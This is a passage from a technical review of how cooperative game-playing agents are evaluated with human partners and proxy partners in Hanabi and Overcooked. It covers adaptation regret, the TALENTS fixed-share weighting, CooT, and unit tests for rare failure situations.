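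Obvious mistakes are probably the most useful thing to count. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The paper estimates that discarding known playable cards 1% more often lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. This estimate goes beyond the data, because no agent in the trial except the random bot made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

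In the follow-up, off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people do not dislike learned agents in general. SmartBot and the other-play agent received similar ratings. The paper describes this as consistent with the 2021 trial, but participants in that trial clearly preferred SmartBot. A larger share of novices in the follow-up could explain the difference, since novices in 2021 rated the two agents about equally.

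A proxy cannot report a preference between partners, so measuring preference requires people. A short questionnaire and a direct choice between two unlabelled agents would be enough to detect a preference as strong as the one found in 2021, if the researchers report results for experienced players and novices separately. Researchers can also use proxy games to measure how often the agent makes moves that its own information rules out.

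### Learning from one game to the next

In the 2021 trial, scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people learning as they played. A proxy with fixed parameters follows the same policy in every game, so it can't reproduce this learning.

A team score earned with a proxy that never adapts can make a poor way of adapting look good. Suppose two cooks, an agent and its partner, must choose the same one of two recipes in each of ten games, and the agent always copies its partner's previous choice. With a proxy that always makes the same recipe, the pair fails at most once. With a person who also copies, if the two start with different recipes, they will both switch every time and fail all ten games. Biswas and colleagues warn that two partners who adapt to each other can keep switching like this without ever settling on a shared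 plan.

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, argue that researchers should measure how quickly an agent improves with a new partner. They think it unreasonable to expect one agent to play well with every expert from the first game. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points that agent i loses over T games while it gets used to partner j:

R_T(i, j) = T · C*ⱼ − E[C¹ᵢⱼ + C²ᵢⱼ + … + Cᵀᵢⱼ]

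Here C*ⱼ is the best score anyone could get with the partner, which they set to 25, and Cᵗᵢⱼ is the team's score in game t. Lower regret is better.

For example, suppose the best possible score is 25 per game. Agent A scores 10 in every game, while agent B scores 5 in each of the first 20 games and 20 in each game after that. After 20 games, A's regret (its total shortfall from the best possible score) is 300 and B's is 400. After 100 games, A's is 1,500 and B's is 800. A would do better in a test of first meetings, but B is the better choice for someone who expects to play with the agent for months.

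Nekoei and colleagues kept training several kinds of agent with new partners and found that they needed millions of games to adapt. At ten minutes a game, a million games would take a person 19 years without a break. Agents trained with off-belief learning eventually reached the highest scores, but a high initial score did not guarantee fast learning. With the most varied set of partners, a simple self-play agent started at about the same level as the off-belief learning agent, was ahead after 20,000 games and was behind after 200,000 games.

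None of these agents had trained to adapt quickly. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent that adapts without further training. Its input includes records of its recent games with the partner, which it uses much as a language model uses examples in a prompt. The records are empty at the first meeting, and each finished game replaces the oldest one. In training, the agent learned to predict the actions of the best response to a partner from records of games with that partner. It adapted within a few games in tests with unfamiliar programs, and people who played with it found it more adaptive and reliable than the alternatives.

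Nekoei and colleagues kept their test partners fixed and left the study of partners that learn for future work. Adaptation regret therefore measures how an agent adapts to its partner, but not how a person would adapt to the agent. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, found only seven works in which both sides genuinely adapted, and almost none that measured whether this improved the team over time.

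### Changing the partner halfway through

People can also change their approach during a game. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built an Overcooked agent called TALENTS to adapt to such changes. They trained a neural network to predict the next actions of many different programs from their recent play, then grouped similar styles. The agent practised with simulated partners from each group and learned a suitable response to each group.

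During a game, TALENTS keeps a weight for each of the K clusters. At every step, each cluster predicts what the partner will do, and the agent updates the weights in two stages:

1. Multiply each weight w_c by exp(−ηℓ_c), where ℓ_c is the cluster's prediction loss and η sets the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Replace each weight with (1 − α)w_c + α/K, where α is a small number.

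The agent then acts as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the largest weight. The second stage, called fixed share, prevents any weight from getting too close to zero.

Fixed share helps the agent adapt faster when its partner changes style. Suppose there are two clusters, η is 1, and each action the partner takes is twice as likely under cluster A as under cluster B. After 50 steps without fixed share, the odds in favour of A are 2⁵⁰ to 1. If the partner then switches to the style of cluster B, the agent needs another 50 steps to return to even odds. With fixed share at α = 0.02, the odds in favour of A never rise much above 50 to 1, and B becomes the more likely cluster six steps after the switch.

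In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner program halfway through the game with one that had different preferences (at step 1,200 in the longer version of the paper). A version of TALENTS without fixed share failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half. An average over games with a constant partner would not reveal this weakness, and the swap is easy to add to any proxy test. But both partners followed fixed policies, so the test measures whether the agent notices a change, not how it handles a person who adapts to it.

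In the trial with people, 119 participants each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, one with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent trained as a best response to a population. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others. Participants also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the best-response agent, but the paper reports no significant advantage over GAMMA on either rating. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless survey answers. Judging by the published statistics, about 86 people remained in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings.

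Nobody in this trial played with the version without fixed share. TALENTS may therefore have done better because of its training partners rather than its ability to adapt during a game. A direct test would have each person play with both versions and compare the scores after the person changes strategy.

A proxy test can cover some of this if researchers build partners that learn. Biswas and colleagues start with fixed, hand-designed policies, train a set of partners to adapt to them, and then train the agent with those adaptive partners. Another set of adaptive partners, kept out of training, could serve as proxies. This assumes that people adapt by working out what their partner is doing and responding to it, which they do not always do. Researchers could check how well the proxies match people by comparing how quickly each improves over their first ten games with the same agent.

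To measure how an agent learns from one game to the next, researchers would have to let it keep its memory between games and report the score for each game in the series, whichever proxies they use. Bard and colleagues' protocol prevents this learning by erasing the agent's memory after every game.

### Testing for rare failures

An agent can have a good average score and still fail badly in an unusual situation. If a situation comes up in one game in 500, a trial of 100 games has an 82% chance of missing it. In a million games with users, it would come up about 2,000 times. Playing more games with a proxy may not help, because the proxy may never create the situation. For example, researchers often remove idle players from human data, so a clone trained on that data may never have learned to go idle.

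Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests, small checks that a piece of code gives the right result in a particular case. To write one for an Overcooked agent, they:

1. Think of a situation that might cause trouble, such as a partner who has left the keyboard.
2. Turn it into a specific position in which any sensible observer would agree on what the agent should do, and set a time limit.
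3. Make several versions with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, since a trained agent may pass one and fail another.
4. Watch trained agents play, play with them, and write new tests for any weaknesses.

If the right action is debatable, they drop the situation. In the test with the absent partner, a soup is ready and the partner stands still. The agent passes if it collects and delivers the soup itself instead of waiting for help. The full set has ten types of test, including these:

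| Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| The partner is blocking a dispenser | Take the object from a counter instead |
| The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

Knott and colleagues ran the tests on agents trained in four new kitchens. They compared the results with a conventional average from games with 20 unfamiliar partners, of which ten were clones and ten were hand-designed planning programs that imitate human habits and limitations. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

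Starting practice games from positions in human records, instead of always from the beginning, generally raised the share of tests that agents passed. But the average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with the planning programs. A researcher who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable in unusual positions.

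In another comparison, agents trained with one planning program and agents trained with one clone earned nearly the same average score, but the first group did better on tests of unusual positions. The two measures agreed elsewhere, as when training with several clones instead of one improved both.

Knott and colleagues checked their tests by running them on a planning program with almost no memory. It passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, so passing them is poor evidence that an agent remembers what its partner has done. The overall percentage also depends on which situations the researchers thought of, and it gives no extra weight to common or serious failures. The paper does not show that agents with higher test scores fail less often with people.

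Researchers who use proxies could run such tests on the same agents and publish each result next to the average score. When a person finds a new failure in a trial, the researchers could turn it into a test for later agents. The same approach would work in Hanabi, with the kind of simulator that off-belief learning uses. One test could give the agent a card that hints have shown to be unplayable and check that the agent never plays it. Another could pair the agent with a bot that plays every card it receives a hint about. After seeing the bot do this several times, the agent should stop hinting at unplayable cards when only one life is left.
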